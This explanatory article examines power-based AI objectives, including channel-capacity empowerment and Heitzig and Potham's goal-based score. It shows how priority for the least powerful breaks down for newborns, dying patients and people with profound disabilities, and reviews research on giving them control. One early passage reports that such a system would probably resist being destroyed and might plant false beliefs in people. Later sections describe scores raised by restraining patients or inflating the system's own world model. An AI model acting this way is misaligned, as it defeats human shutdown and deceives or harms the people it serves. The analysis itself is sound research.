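# People whose power cannot be raised: floor effects in AI objectives that put the least powerful first

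## Protecting human power, and the people who have least of it

A power-based objective directs an artificial intelligence (AI) system to protect or increase what people can do, rather than to satisfy preferences it has guessed. Human power here means a person's ability to achieve any of a range of goals, including goals they do not hold today. AI safety researchers have proposed several ways to quantify this ability, and some want a system that affects many people to prioritize whoever has the least of it. This priority causes difficulty when people have almost no power and may stay that way whatever the system does: newborn infants, people in the last hours of life, and people with the most severe cognitive impairments.

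### Why power and not preferences

The more familiar way to make a system helpful is to have it learn what people want. In an assistance game, a framework that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2016, the machine starts uncertain about a person's utility function (a numerical measure of how much the person values each outcome) and learns about it through interaction. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that this approach requires that a true utility function exist and be identifiable. People change their goals, and quite different goals can produce the same behaviour, so observing someone may never show which goals they have. A capable system that infers the wrong goals will still pursue them effectively.

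Under their proposal, the system needs a model of how a person would act given each possible goal, and a model of how the world would respond. It forms no belief about which goals anyone actually has. An earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), includes a small simulation of the idea. A robot and a simulated person shared a grid of cells, and a locked door stood between the person and the cell they wanted to reach. The robot did not know which cell that was, so it treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of the way. With one person and a tiny world, the simulation is only a proof of concept, but it shows a robot learning to help without guessing the person's goal.

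The other motive is fear of losing control. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that people could lose their influence gradually, as AI systems take over one task after another. A system that only satisfies people's wants could make every decision itself and still score well on its objective. If the objective included human power, the score would fall as people lost power.

Heitzig and Potham list several awkward consequences of their proposal. The system would probably stop people from destroying it, because that would permanently end its assistance. In some situations, it might also give people false beliefs about one another if that raised their power overall. Heitzig and Potham ask for independent attempts to break the whole approach.

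### Counting power in bits

The oldest measure in use comes from robotics. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined "empowerment" as a channel capacity, a quantity from communication theory. If a person's actions are treated as messages that someone could read from the later state of the world, channel-capacity empowerment is the most information those actions can carry into that state.

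The unit is the bit, and one bit is one yes-or-no choice. A sure choice among k outcomes is worth log2 k bits, so two outcomes make 1 bit, four make 2, and eight make 3. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), someone whose actions do nothing has zero bits, and someone who can reliably put the world into any of N distinguishable states has log2 N. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, sets out a version in which the channel runs from an agent's actions to its own later sensations. In that version, an effect that the agent never perceives adds nothing.

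Engineers have begun to train assistants on approximations of this quantity. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding assistant built on the principle that predictable text gives a programmer little influence over what happens next. A language model estimated how predictable each continuation of a program was, and the assistant learned to write the predictable stretch and stop where the programmer had a real decision to make. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong baseline 78% of the time and accepted its suggestions 31% more often, although it made 38% fewer of them. The sample is small and all the users were coders, but the study shows that developers can train a working product this way without asking users what they intend.

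A weakness of channel capacity is that it does not depend on the person's goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows this with a constructed example. A person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. The robot can either open the routes to the goals and freeze a board of seven switches, or free the switches and block every route. With the switches free, the person can produce eight distinguishable results at each step (flip any one of seven, or none), so the capacity is 3 × log2 8 = 9 bits. With the routes open, the person can attain any of the four goals with certainty, but the capacity is only log2 13, about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised channel capacity would therefore free the switches and leave the person unable to attain any of the goals.

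Heitzig and Potham's goal-based power score avoids this by measuring, again in bits, how many goals a person would attain if they tried, and how reliably. A sure choice among k goals still scores log2 k, while goals that a person would attain only by luck count for less. Ruiz-Serra and Heitzig's group do not claim that either this measure or channel capacity is a safe objective by itself.

### From one person to many

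When a system affects several people, helping one can leave another worse off. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants in small simulated grid worlds to increase one user's empowerment while a bystander pursued their own goals. The assistant could move boxes, which block paths. Compared with a reference assistant, the trained assistant reduced the bystander's influence in 27% to 96% of the generated environments, depending on the conditions. The objective did not include the bystander, so the assistant was not trying to harm them. One of the paper's everyday examples is a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for colleagues to coordinate their own work.

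A system that serves many people needs a rule for combining their scores, and leaving someone out means giving them a weight of zero. The scores are measured in bits, which are logarithms, so each extra bit doubles a person's options wherever they start. If the system simply adds the scores, it treats going from two options to four as equal to going from one million to two million. If the second doubling is easier to bring about, the system will put its effort into helping the person who already has a million options.

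Many people will find that result wrong, and several moral traditions can explain why. Heitzig and Potham write of a duty to empower others, "especially those with little power", which they note has been defended by consequentialist, Kantian and virtue-ethical authors. They also worry about a person's last remaining choice. Someone who loses their only bit of power has nothing left to decide, and in their 2025 paper they set their formula so that no gain to any one other person who already has at least one bit can make up for that loss. This reflects the idea of minimal individual rights, which protect each person from losing everything for the sake of a larger total.

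Two simple rules express priority for the least powerful in its purest form. Maximin ranks outcomes only by the score of the worst-off person. Leximin does the same but breaks ties by the score of the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on. Suppose a system must choose among three plans for three people, with these results in bits:

| Plan | Lowest score | Middle score | Highest score | Sum |
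|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 | 8 | 15 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 5 | 12 |

Summing everyone's power favours plan A. Maximin ranks B and C above A, because the worst-off person has two bits instead of one, but it ties B with C. Leximin ranks C first, because the second-worst-off person has five bits there and only three in B. Heitzig and Potham instead use a smooth formula with an inequality-aversion parameter, ξ. The larger ξ is, the more the least powerful count.

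### Three ways to have very little power

The floor is the lowest power score in a population, and an unraisable person is someone at the floor whose score no available action can increase. Infants, dying people and people with severe cognitive impairments are the most likely candidates, but all they have in common is a low score at a given moment.

A newborn can do very little on purpose, but nearly all newborns who survive will become able to do a great deal. How much depends heavily on early conditions such as nutrition, safety and whether anyone teaches them to read. So it may be impossible to raise a newborn's present power score but still possible to raise their future score substantially.

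A person in the last hours of life may have had as much power as anyone a month ago, but if they have lost consciousness, there may be no action of theirs left for a system to make effective. Any help that works by raising their future power comes too late. But many terminally ill people with months to live are making some of the most consequential decisions of their lives, and a system could help them carry them out.

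A person with a profound intellectual disability may have a low score for decades. They are unlikely to leave the floor soon by growing up or dying, so a rule based only on the bottom of the distribution could prioritize the same person year after year. Those decades also allow small gains to add up, if such gains are possible.

In all three cases, the low number may be partly a measurement floor, reflecting the limits of the test or the model rather than those of the person. A model that doesn't represent slight head turns will miss whatever someone can express with them.

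A system serving a household or a small firm might never meet such people, but one serving a large population always would. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects* of 2024 puts births at roughly 132 million a year and deaths at roughly 62 million, or some 250 births and nearly 120 deaths a minute. Very many of those deaths, though not all, follow a long unconscious phase. As for lasting impairment, Pallab Maulik and colleagues pooled population studies in 2011 and estimated that about 1% of people have an intellectual disability. The fourth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual put 1% to 2% of those cases in the profound range. Together these figures imply one or two people in every 10,000, or about a million worldwide. The estimates are old and the category is imprecise, but the argument would hold even if they were off by a factor of ten.

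Turnover does not help either, because maximin depends only on the lowest score, not on whose score it is. When one infant grows out of the bottom position, a newborn takes their place, so the position stays occupied even though most people in it are there only temporarily.

### The dilemma

Under maximin, if the lowest possible score is zero and one person will have zero bits whatever the system does, every available action gets a value of zero. Opening schools and hospitals to millions of people ties with locking the same people in their homes, because neither changes the minimum. A system that followed this objective would have no reason to choose one action over another.

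Suppose instead that a device could raise the worst-off person's score, but only by a hundredth of a bit. Maximin ranks using it above any action that leaves the minimum unchanged, including one that would give a million other people several bits each. Under channel-capacity empowerment, even wiring a newborn's reflex kicks to a panel of coloured lamps could count as an increase in power, since different movements would now lead to distinguishable states of the room. The objective no longer ranks all actions equally, but it is distorted because it favours whatever raises the lowest score, however slightly.

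An objective meant to protect the least powerful thus seems either to ignore everyone or to serve almost no one. It may well fail to help even the person at the bottom, who may have no use for the lamps. But the argument depends on three assumptions: that power is a single score at a single moment, that this score is accurate, and that the lowest score takes absolute priority over everything else. Someone could reject any of these and still aim to help the least powerful first.

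The AI papers have hardly addressed the problem. Heitzig and Potham name two issues that may arise in very large contexts in the conclusions of both their 2025 and 2026 papers. One is population ethics, which deals with how to compare populations that differ in size or membership, and the other is who counts as human. The floor effect is a somewhat different issue, because it remains even if one fixes the population and agrees that every newborn and dying patient in it is human. The dilemma gets harder the more firmly one includes them. The November 2026 paper by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a direct follow-up on the measures, covers a single human and leaves the case of several for later work. Yang and colleagues simulate two people, but both can move and act on their surroundings, and the assistant's objective covers only one of them.

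## What power measures record for a person who cannot act

A person who cannot act may still get a score other than zero. Channel-capacity empowerment can give a high score to someone who moves without intending anything. Heitzig and Potham's goal-based power score mostly avoids that mistake, but it can give a person with no influence a score anywhere from below zero to more than five bits, depending on how the modeller defines the goals and how predictable the person's surroundings are.

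### Reflexes and cries

Channel capacity is zero when the chance of each outcome is the same whatever the person does, as *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) explains. This can be true even while the world is changing. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026), which warns against confusing motion with control, includes a small model that keeps changing state but allows only one action, and its capacity is zero over one, two and three steps. An unconscious patient is in much the same position, since nurses come and go and the heart keeps beating without the patient controlling any of it.

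Newborns do move, though, and the definition doesn't require movements to be intentional. If crying reliably brings a parent and silence does not, the newborn has one bit of channel capacity, whether or not they cry to bring someone. How much infants can really control is an empirical question, but the answer would not change that capacity.

The calculation also assumes that the agent can choose its actions without constraints, as *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) points out, and such a person may lack that freedom. It uses whichever mix of actions would carry the most information. In an example from the 2012 paper, 99 of 100 actions have the same effect and one has a different effect. If the agent picks at random, its actions carry less than a tenth of a bit, but the capacity is a full bit because the calculation assumes that the agent takes the odd action half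 the time. Someone who makes a certain movement by accident, once in a hundred tries, therefore has the same capacity as someone who can make it at will.

This means a system could raise a person's score without helping them. Suppose it fits sensors to a newborn's legs and connects them to a bank of switches in another building. Each second, each leg can kick or stay still, which gives four patterns, or 2 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that in a deterministic world, capacity is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable histories, so if the switches keep a record of every second for a minute, the newborn's capacity is 120 bits. A sure choice among a thousand careers gives about 10 bits. The newborn's life has not changed, and the system could raise the score again by sampling the kicks more often.

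A modeller can limit this by using the version of the measure that counts only effects the person perceives. The distant switches would then add nothing, though lamps above the cot would still count. A modeller can also decide which parts of the future count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) calls this choice the "sensor". For a newborn, the modeller might include warmth, food and company, and leave out switches. That seems sensible, but it requires someone to decide what matters to the newborn, and much of the reason for measuring power was to avoid such decisions.

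### How the goal-based score works

Heitzig and Potham begin with a list of possible goals. A goal is a set of states of the world, and a person attains it when the world enters one of those states. For each goal g, the system calculates a number C(g) between 0 and 1:

- If the present state already satisfies the goal, C(g) = 1.
- If not, and events continue, C(g) = γ × the expected value of C(g) one step later.
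- If events end with the goal unattained, C(g) = 0.

Here C is the chance of attaining the goal, discounted for delay by a factor γ, slightly below 1, at each step. With γ = 0.99, a goal that the person is sure to attain in one step has C = 0.99, and one that takes two steps has C of about 0.98. If the person has a 50% chance of attaining the goal at the next step and none afterwards, C is 0.495.

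The person's score, I, combines these numbers:

I = log2 of the sum of C(g)^ζ over all goals

Because the exponent ζ is greater than 1, goals that a person can reliably attain count for more. With ζ = 2 and ignoring the discount, two goals that a person can attain for sure contribute 2 to the sum, while four goals with a 50% chance each contribute 4 × 0.25 = 1. With ζ = 1, both sets would contribute 2. The logarithm makes the bits from independent choices add up. The value of I depends only on how attainable the goals are, not on what they are.

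C also depends on how the system's model predicts the person would act if they had a given goal. In one of Heitzig and Potham's models, a rationality parameter β sets how reliably someone picks the action that serves their goal. At β = 0, the person acts at random. Heitzig and Potham suggest mixing this deliberate behaviour with habits, which may have little to do with the goal. A realistic model of a newborn would consist almost entirely of reflexes. If the newborn would kick in the same way whatever their goal, each C is the chance that the outcome happens anyway, and connecting the kicks to switches does not make the newborn any more able to attain a goal.

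The same feature can work against people who do choose, but badly. Heitzig and Potham show that a system maximizing this score would offer a person roughly (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, to avoid overwhelming them. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is about 19. The number falls as β falls, and drops to one for someone who chooses close to randomly.

Suppose a person with a severe cognitive impairment has two buttons for two different outcomes and presses the one they want 65% of the time. If only those outcomes count as goals and we ignore the discount, the sum is 2 × 0.65² = 0.845, and its base-2 logarithm gives a score of −0.24 bits. With a single button that always works, they would score 0 bits, so the system could raise their score by taking a button away, even though they were using both better than chance. At ζ = 2, two options score higher than one only if the person gets what they want more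 than about 71% of the time. Channel capacity instead overstates this person's power, at a full bit, because it counts only whether both buttons work.

Helping the person choose more reliably is a better remedy than removing the button. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham let β vary with the situation, which gives the system a reason to create conditions in which people choose more reliably. They also show that it would sometimes ask for confirmation. If the person in the example had to press the same button twice in a row, starting again whenever the presses differed, they would get the right outcome about 78% of the time, provided their errors were independent, which is enough to justify keeping both buttons. Someone who presses at random would gain nothing from repetition, and for them one button would still score higher.

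### Why zero is not always the floor

In the 2026 paper, every possible state of the world must satisfy at least one goal on the list. The present state therefore contributes at least 1 to the sum. Since log2 1 = 0, nobody can score below 0 bits.

The 2025 paper instead lists goals whose outcomes exclude one another, such as the state of the world at a particular time, so a person has not usually attained any of them yet. The sum can then be less than 1, which makes the score negative. If one outcome is certain whatever the person does, they have 0 bits. If k outcomes are equally likely whatever they do, and ζ = 2, they have −log2 k bits, which is −4 for 16 outcomes and about −10 for a thousand. The score has no fixed minimum, because the lowest possible score falls as the modeller distinguishes more outcomes.

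An appendix to the 2026 paper repeats this calculation, again counting only outcomes as goals, to explain why ζ = 2 is a natural choice. When the person can choose any outcome, the person has all the power and "nature" has none. When the outcome is random, nature has all the power, and when it is certain whatever the person does, neither has any. Setting ζ = 2 puts the random case as far below zero as full control is above it.

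### When predictability counts as power

Suppose a person has no influence over which of 16 outcomes comes next, and nothing happens after that outcome. Heitzig and Potham do not work through this exact case, but the scores follow from their published equations. For the 2026 score, let γ = 0.99 and ζ = 2, and let every state, including the present one, be a goal.

| Situation | Channel capacity | 2025 score | 2026 score |
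|---|---|---|---|
| No influence, outcome random | 0 | −4 | 0.09 |
| No influence, outcome certain | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Free choice among all 16 | 4 | 4 | 4.06 |

In the last column, the present state adds 1 to the sum in every row. When the outcome is random, each of the 16 possible outcomes has C = 0.99/16. Their squares add only 0.06, so the sum is 1.06 and its log2 is 0.09 bits. When one outcome is certain, it adds 0.99², or 0.98, so the sum is 1.98 and its log2 is 0.99 bits. When the person can choose any of the 16, each adds 0.98, so the sum is 16.68 and its log2 is 4.06 bits.

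Going from the first row to the second raises the score by 0.9 bits in the 2026 version and 4 bits in the 2025 version, but gives the person no more influence. Making a powerless person's outcome predictable therefore counts as empowering them. It can count for more than giving them some real influence. Suppose they could get whichever of the 16 outcomes they wanted 20% of the time, instead of the 6% they would get by chance. Their 2026 score would be 0.70 bits, which is less than they would have with no influence and a fixed outcome. They would need to succeed more than 25% of the time to score higher than that.

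This changes which strange interventions would raise the score. Connecting a newborn's random kicks to four patterns of coloured lamps raises channel capacity, but if the surroundings are otherwise fixed, it lowers the 2026 score from 0.99 to 0.32 bits because the next state becomes less predictable. Similarly, if a restless patient cannot direct their movements, a system could raise their score by tying them down. A rigid institutional routine would also produce a higher score than a varied day at home for anyone who could influence neither.

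The preference for certainty is deliberate. Heitzig and Potham argue that someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has more power than someone who can choose between two coin tosses, and in the 2025 paper they say they want the system to reduce uncertainty. This is convincing for people who can act, since a bus that runs on time lets passengers do more than one that might not come. But the argument depends on being able to choose, and someone who cannot choose has no use for a reliable timetable. A calm and predictable ward may well improve that person's welfare, or add to their carers' power by making the carers' work easier, but it does not add to the person's own power.

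The effect comes entirely from the exponent. At ζ = 1, the two rows without influence would tie at 0.99 bits. Heitzig and Potham's axioms allow any ζ above 1, but not 1 itself. At ζ = 1.1, the gap shrinks to about 0.2 bits, and the person with two buttons would need to be right only about 53% of the time to keep both, but the system would also do less to make outcomes reliable for everyone else.

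Another possibility is to subtract the score the same person would have if they acted without regard to any goal. Someone with no influence would then always score zero. But the system could increase the difference by making the results of careless actions more random, which would help nobody.

### A passive onlooker

The 0.99 bits for a certain outcome come instead from counting every state as a goal. This effect grows with time. For someone with no influence over a very long series of events, each of which follows inevitably from the one before, the present state contributes 1 to the sum, the next 0.99², the one after that 0.99⁴, and so on. The total approaches 50.25, or about 5.65 bits, which is higher than the score of the person in the table who freely chose among 16 outcomes.

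The comparison is somewhat unfair because the chooser's world ended after one step. Over 100 steps, someone with a reliable yes-or-no choice at each step would have about 98 bits, against 5.4 for the onlooker. The credit for just lasting is therefore too small to matter much for people with ordinary abilities. For someone who cannot act, it is the whole score, and it varies with things unrelated to power. If a coin toss decided each step, the onlooker's score would fall from 5.65 bits to 0.97. If instead the modeller halved each time step and adjusted the discount to match, the score would rise from 5.65 bits to 6.64.

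The formula for I does not require every state to be a goal. In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham offer this as an alternative to a hand-written list of goals, because such a list invites distortion and manipulation. A modeller might split one kind of goal into many variants and leave another as a single broad entry, and the score would then depend on the splitting. Using every state avoids the need for a list, but it makes the score depend on how finely the model divides the world. Heitzig and Potham had rejected single-state goals for much the same reason in a footnote to the 2025 paper, where they said such goals were implausibly specific and would behave badly when someone refined the model.

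The 2025 rule forbids the states in a goal from leading to one another. Under that rule, with goals set for a single date, the onlooker has 0 bits. The 5.65 bits therefore come from the goal set, and a modeller can remove them by changing it. The danger is greater if the system builds or adjusts its own model, because it could then raise a powerless person's score by describing the world in more detail. Heitzig and Potham warn of this kind of "wishful thinking", in which training produces convenient but inaccurate world models and goal sets.

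### Coma and death

The supplement to the 2025 paper contains one case of a person who cannot act. A robot can give someone a pill that causes a permanent coma. The person can attain many goals while awake but only one in the coma, staying alive, so their power is 0 bits from then on. Having the pill gives them one more option, but they might take it. If the person has an effective 100 goals while awake and the robot gives great weight to the future, it hands over the pill only if the chance that they take it at any given step is less than about one in a million.

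The comatose person's score of 0 bits assumes that they are certain to survive. If the only possible outcomes were being alive or dead at some date, and each was equally likely, the sum would be 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 and the score −1 bit. The system could bring the score back to 0 by ensuring either that the person lived or that they died, because the score depends only on how attainable the goals are. A system that also counted later power would favor survival if the person might wake up, but a person in a permanent coma has no later power to gain.

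Neither paper treats death separately. Their equations have a fixed set of people, and the goals are states of the world, which continues after someone dies. A dead person who stayed in the set would therefore score the same as the onlooker, 5.65 bits in a long and fully predictable world. Removing the dead from the set avoids this absurd result, but then each death changes the population, and whether the total rises or falls depends on the rule for combining people's scores.

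## Whether infants, dying people and people with severe cognitive impairments can be given more control

The examples so far assumed that a person had no influence and could gain none. For a real person, that conclusion rests on a test, a diagnosis or a carer's impression, any of which can be wrong. Someone who could control even one thing with the right switch is not unraisable, even if they are currently at the floor. Researchers have often succeeded in giving control to newborns, adults with profound disabilities and patients who do not respond to speech, although many chose participants who seemed likely to benefit.

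### When the low score comes from the test

A person is at a real floor if they have no control and nothing available would give them any. A measurement floor can arise because the test has no lower score or because it doesn't measure what the person can do.

IQ tests are a well-studied example. The widely used Stanford-Binet has ten subtests, each with an average score of 10 and a lowest score of 1, and its standard overall IQ goes no lower than 40. *Improving IQ measurement in intellectual disabilities using true deviation from population norms* (Sansone, Schneider and colleagues, 2014) analysed the results of 311 people with autism or fragile X syndrome, an inherited cause of intellectual disability. All had an IQ below 70 and the lowest score on at least one subtest. Among the 195 people with IQs in the 40s, 82.6% of subtest scores were the lowest possible. On one verbal subtest, people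 who had earned anywhere from 0 to 24 points all scored 1.

Sansone and colleagues rescored the tests from the original points. They took each person's total, subtracted the average for that age, and divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the average. A ten-year-old with 10 points on a subtest where the average is 24.31 and the standard deviation is 3.37 scores 4.25 standard deviations below average, whereas the usual scoring stops at three. With the new scores, IQ accounted for 26% of the variation in everyday living skills, up from 23%, and 40% of the variation in a separate test of non-verbal reasoning, up from 32%. These gains are modest, but individuals can differ widely. Two participants with an IQ of 40 scored 61 and 32 on the scale of everyday skills, which runs from 20 to 160.

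Rescoring cannot help someone who earned no points. On a verbal reasoning subtest, 47% of participants scored zero, but on a non-verbal spatial subtest only 0.3% did, so the number of people at the floor depended heavily on the task. *Assessing general cognitive and adaptive abilities in adults with Down syndrome*, a systematic review, reports a similar spread in raw scores. About half the scores on one older test's subtests were at the floor, compared with about 9% on a vocabulary test and almost none on a short IQ test.

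A power score could go wrong in the same way as an IQ score if the system's model included only speech and hand movements. Measures of improvement have this weakness too. *Characterisation of Quality of Life and Its Utility as a Descriptor* (Ballard and Chapman, 2026) reviewed 31 publications on adults with profound intellectual disabilities and concluded that existing quality-of-life scales are not responsive enough to detect the effects of health interventions. A system that used such a scale to evaluate its help could find no effect even when the help had worked.

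### Infants

In 1980, Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer gave ten newborns less than three days old a nipple connected to recording equipment. According to Artful Parent's *Newborns who calm at their mother's voice*, the length of the pauses between a baby's bursts of sucking determined whether it heard a recording of its mother reading a Dr. Seuss story or a recording of another woman. The newborns produced their mother's voice more often, and later experiments repeated the result. A baby who always got whichever of the two recordings it wanted would have 1 bit of power.

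This method can detect control only in a baby who has a preference, because a baby who does not mind which voice it hears produces the same data as one who cannot control the recording. In 1984, DeCasper and Phyllis Prescott offered newborns a choice between their father's voice and another man's and found no preference, even though newborns can tell such voices apart.

Experiments with slightly older infants often use a mobile hung above the cot. *Making the World Behave* describes the standard procedure, which Carolyn Rovee-Collier developed. An experimenter ties a ribbon to one of the infant's legs and attaches the other end to an empty stand for three minutes, to the mobile for nine, and to the empty stand again for three. While the ribbon is attached to the mobile, more kicking moves it more, and infants typically kick more. In 1972, John Watson and Craig Ramey gave eight-week-olds a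 pressure-sensitive pillow for ten minutes a day over two weeks. Infants who could turn a mobile by pressing the pillow with their heads came to press more. Infants whose mobile turned by itself did not, so seeing a mobile move was not enough to explain the increase.

However, more kicking does not prove control. *Infants in Control* (Bednarski, Rothmaler and colleagues, 2025) points out that a reward can make a movement more frequent without the infant steering it. Infants often kick even more after the experimenter disconnects the mobile, which some researchers interpreted as testing whether it still worked. But in one experiment the extra kicking was not specific to the leg that had been tied to the mobile, so it may have been frustration. The effect also seems less robust in laboratories than in infants' homes, according to *6-Month-Old Infants' Sensitivity to Contingency in a Variant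 of the Mobile Paradigm* (Tcaci Popescu, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021).

Bednarski and colleagues designed a task in which infants had to change where they looked to uncover hidden objects. They showed 45 infants aged 6 to 10 months a picture with objects in two opposite corners, then covered it with a plain colour. An eye tracker removed a small square of the cover wherever the infant looked. The objects were in different corners in different trials, and the infants looked more towards the corners where the objects were hidden. This is better evidence of control than a general increase in movement, but an infant might look towards a remembered object without noticing that looking removed the cover. Another seven infants provided too few usable trials, which could reflect boredom as easily as a lack of control.

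### People with profound disabilities

A microswitch is a sensor that detects a small movement, such as a turn of the head, and turns on something the user likes. Giulio Lancioni and colleagues have tested such devices for many years, mostly by comparing each participant's own movements with and without a reward. They record how often the person makes the movement when nothing follows (the baseline), then set the device to respond with music or another reward, turn the reward off, and turn it on again.

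Lancioni, Alberti and colleagues (2025), in *A Technology System to Help People With Multiple Disabilities*, worked with eight adults with severe to profound intellectual disability who could not speak, had limited movement, and were blind or nearly so. Their everyday skills matched those of children aged from under one to just over two. Each sat at a desk with two objects within reach. When a webcam detected a hand touching one, a computer played about ten seconds of music, voices or other sounds the person liked. Lancioni, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *A microswitch-aided program to enable people with extensive multiple disabilities*, gave ten people aged 13 to 45 two switches each, placed where each person could move best.

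The table gives the lowest and highest of the participants' average numbers of responses per session.

| Phase | Touching objects, 8 people, 5 minutes | Two switches, 10 people, 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First baseline | 3 to 6.5 | 2.5 to 9 |
| First period with rewards | 10 to 18 | 13 to 25 |
| Second baseline | 2 to 10 | 3.5 to 11.5 |
| Second period with rewards | 13 to 19.5 | 24.5 to 35.5 |

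In the 2025 study, the most active participant's 19.5 touches would have produced music for about 195 of the 300 seconds in a session. When the rewards played throughout, whatever the participants did, the number of touches stayed low. This shows that the participants were responding to the connection between touching and music, not just becoming livelier because music was on.

In the 2022 study, every participant's total switch use rose. Five people used both switches significantly more often from the first period with rewards, and the other five increased their use of only one. Nine of the participants were also observed for smiles, excited movements and similar signs of happiness. On average, these appeared in 7% to 66% of observation intervals with the switches, depending on the person, and in 0.3% to 9% in their usual surroundings. The usual surroundings offered no chosen music, so this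 comparison can't separate the pleasure of control from the pleasure of music. Lancioni and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which people seemed happier when they controlled the rewards than when the rewards came automatically.

Everyone in these two studies already had a movement that could work a sensor and a visible liking for something the researchers could provide, so the results do not give a success rate for everyone with a profound disability. But a person without an obvious movement may still be able to use a sensor. Lancioni, Tota and colleagues worked with two girls, aged 4 and 12, who had no response they could make good use of. With sensors for the chin and eyelids, both responded more than at baseline, and still did so three weeks after the programme ended.

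Some evidence suggests that such gains can last. *A Comprehensive Approach to Rehabilitation Interventions in Patients with Angelman Syndrome* describes a study in which seven children with this genetic condition learned to use microswitches and kept the skill for two years. The wider literature is fragmented. In 2023, Kuld, Frielink and colleagues reviewed 76 articles on supporting self-determination in people with severe or profound intellectual disabilities. The studies covered 631 people in samples of 1 to 95, and only four tested interventions similar enough for the reviewers to pool the results. Trials in which nobody learned anything may also be less likely to be published.

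The people who still cannot be given more control are those in whom no one has found a voluntary movement, or anything they seem to enjoy. Their number is hard to estimate because studies like these screen them out at the start.

### Patients who do not respond

Some patients cannot move at all on request but can still follow instructions in their heads, a condition doctors call cognitive motor dissociation. In 2006, Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned the brain of a 23-year-old woman who had been in a vegetative state (awake, but with no outward sign of awareness) for five months after an injury. They asked her to imagine playing tennis, then walking through her home. According to *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury*, her brain activity was similar to that of healthy volunteers.

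Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, looked for brain responses to commands in 353 adults with brain injuries at six centres in several countries. At the bedside, 241 of them did not respond to commands. The researchers gave patients tasks such as imagining opening and closing a hand, and measured their brain activity with a scanner, electrodes on the scalp, or both. Of the 241 patients who had not responded at the bedside, 60 (25%) showed a response in their brain activity.

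*Can she hear me?* (2026) gives "up to 1 in 4" for patients diagnosed as vegetative. That is slightly high on these data, because the 241 patients included some who showed signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. The percentages Bodien and colleagues report imply about one in five for patients in a coma or vegetative state.

The tests also miss many people. Of another 112 patients who could follow commands or speak intelligibly at the bedside, only 43 (38%) responded on the brain tests. If the tests missed the same proportion of unresponsive patients who can follow commands, and produced no false alarms, about two-thirds of the unresponsive patients would be able to follow commands. Neither assumption is safe, so that figure is not a real estimate, but a negative result is still weak evidence that a patient cannot follow commands. The detection rate ranged from 2%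 to 45% between centres, which used different tasks and recruited different patients. Patients with long-standing injuries had also survived long enough to reach a specialist hospital, so the 25% may not apply to unresponsive patients in general.

Detecting a patient's response gives the patient power only if the response changes something. In 2010, Martin Monti and colleagues showed that one patient out of 54 could answer yes-or-no questions in a scanner by imagining tennis for one answer and walking around a house for the other. A reliable answer gives the patient 1 bit of power if someone acts on it, but this patient could not communicate at all outside the scanner.

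Some patients can gain control through a small movement. *Technology-based intervention programs to promote stimulation control and communication in post-coma persons* describes microswitch programmes that use a closing eyelid or a moving finger. One programme was for a 41-year-old woman 15 years after a car accident. Doctors had considered her vegetative for many years, and later judged her to be minimally conscious. She was still except for occasional lip movements. *Technology-aided programs for post-coma patients* reports that people in a minimally conscious state learned to turn on preferred music or other stimulation themselves. People who had recovered further could choose among several options.

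In Bodien and colleagues' study, 181 of the unresponsive patients showed no sign of awareness on the brain tests either. Some probably had no awareness. Others may have been asleep or deaf, or found the task too demanding, and the results do not distinguish between these cases.

### People who are dying

The best-supported ways to give dying people more control take effect before the last hours. In 2013, Barbara Gomes and colleagues pooled seven trials and found that home palliative care roughly doubled patients' odds of dying at home. This counts as more power for people who wanted to die at home, but not for those who would have preferred a hospice.

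A trial of treatment planning came closer to measuring control, because it compared what people wanted with what happened. Karen Detering and colleagues (2010) offered help with planning future care to about half of 309 hospital patients aged 80 or over. Fifty-six of the patients died within six months. Staff knew and followed the wishes of 25 of the 29 who had been offered help, and of 8 of the 27 who had not. These patients depended on others to carry out their decisions, and by the end many could no longer have repeated them. If someone writes an instruction on Monday and loses consciousness on Wednesday, the instruction still shapes their treatment. But a system that calculated their power only on Wednesday would not count that influence, so its objective would give it no reason to have helped them write the instruction.

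Communication has improved most for people who are losing the ability to move. In amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), the nerves that control the muscles gradually fail, so a switch that works now may be useless in a few months. *Stage-Based Communication Rehabilitation in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis (ALS)* (2025) reports a trial of a microswitch system called LeMMS in patients who could no longer operate an earlier switch. All of them could use it after one training session and were still using it six months later. At 12 months, 45% were still using it, seven patients had died, and three had moved to eye-tracking devices.

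Electrodes in the brain can bypass the muscles. In 2024, Nicholas Card and colleagues described a 45-year-old man with ALS whose speech most people could no longer understand. When he tried to speak, a computer turned his brain signals into words with about 97% accuracy, and he used it for conversation over more than eight months. Ujwal Chaudhary and colleagues (2022) worked with a man with ALS who could no longer even move his eyes reliably. He learned to select letters, at about one a minute, by using his brain signals to raise and lower a tone, but he produced intelligible messages on fewer than half of the days he tried.

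Each of these implants served one person and required surgery and a team of researchers. The implants also depended on the person still being able to make decisions, so a permanently unconscious person in the last hours of life is the clearest case, in any of the groups, of someone whose power really cannot be raised.

### What a response rate says about power

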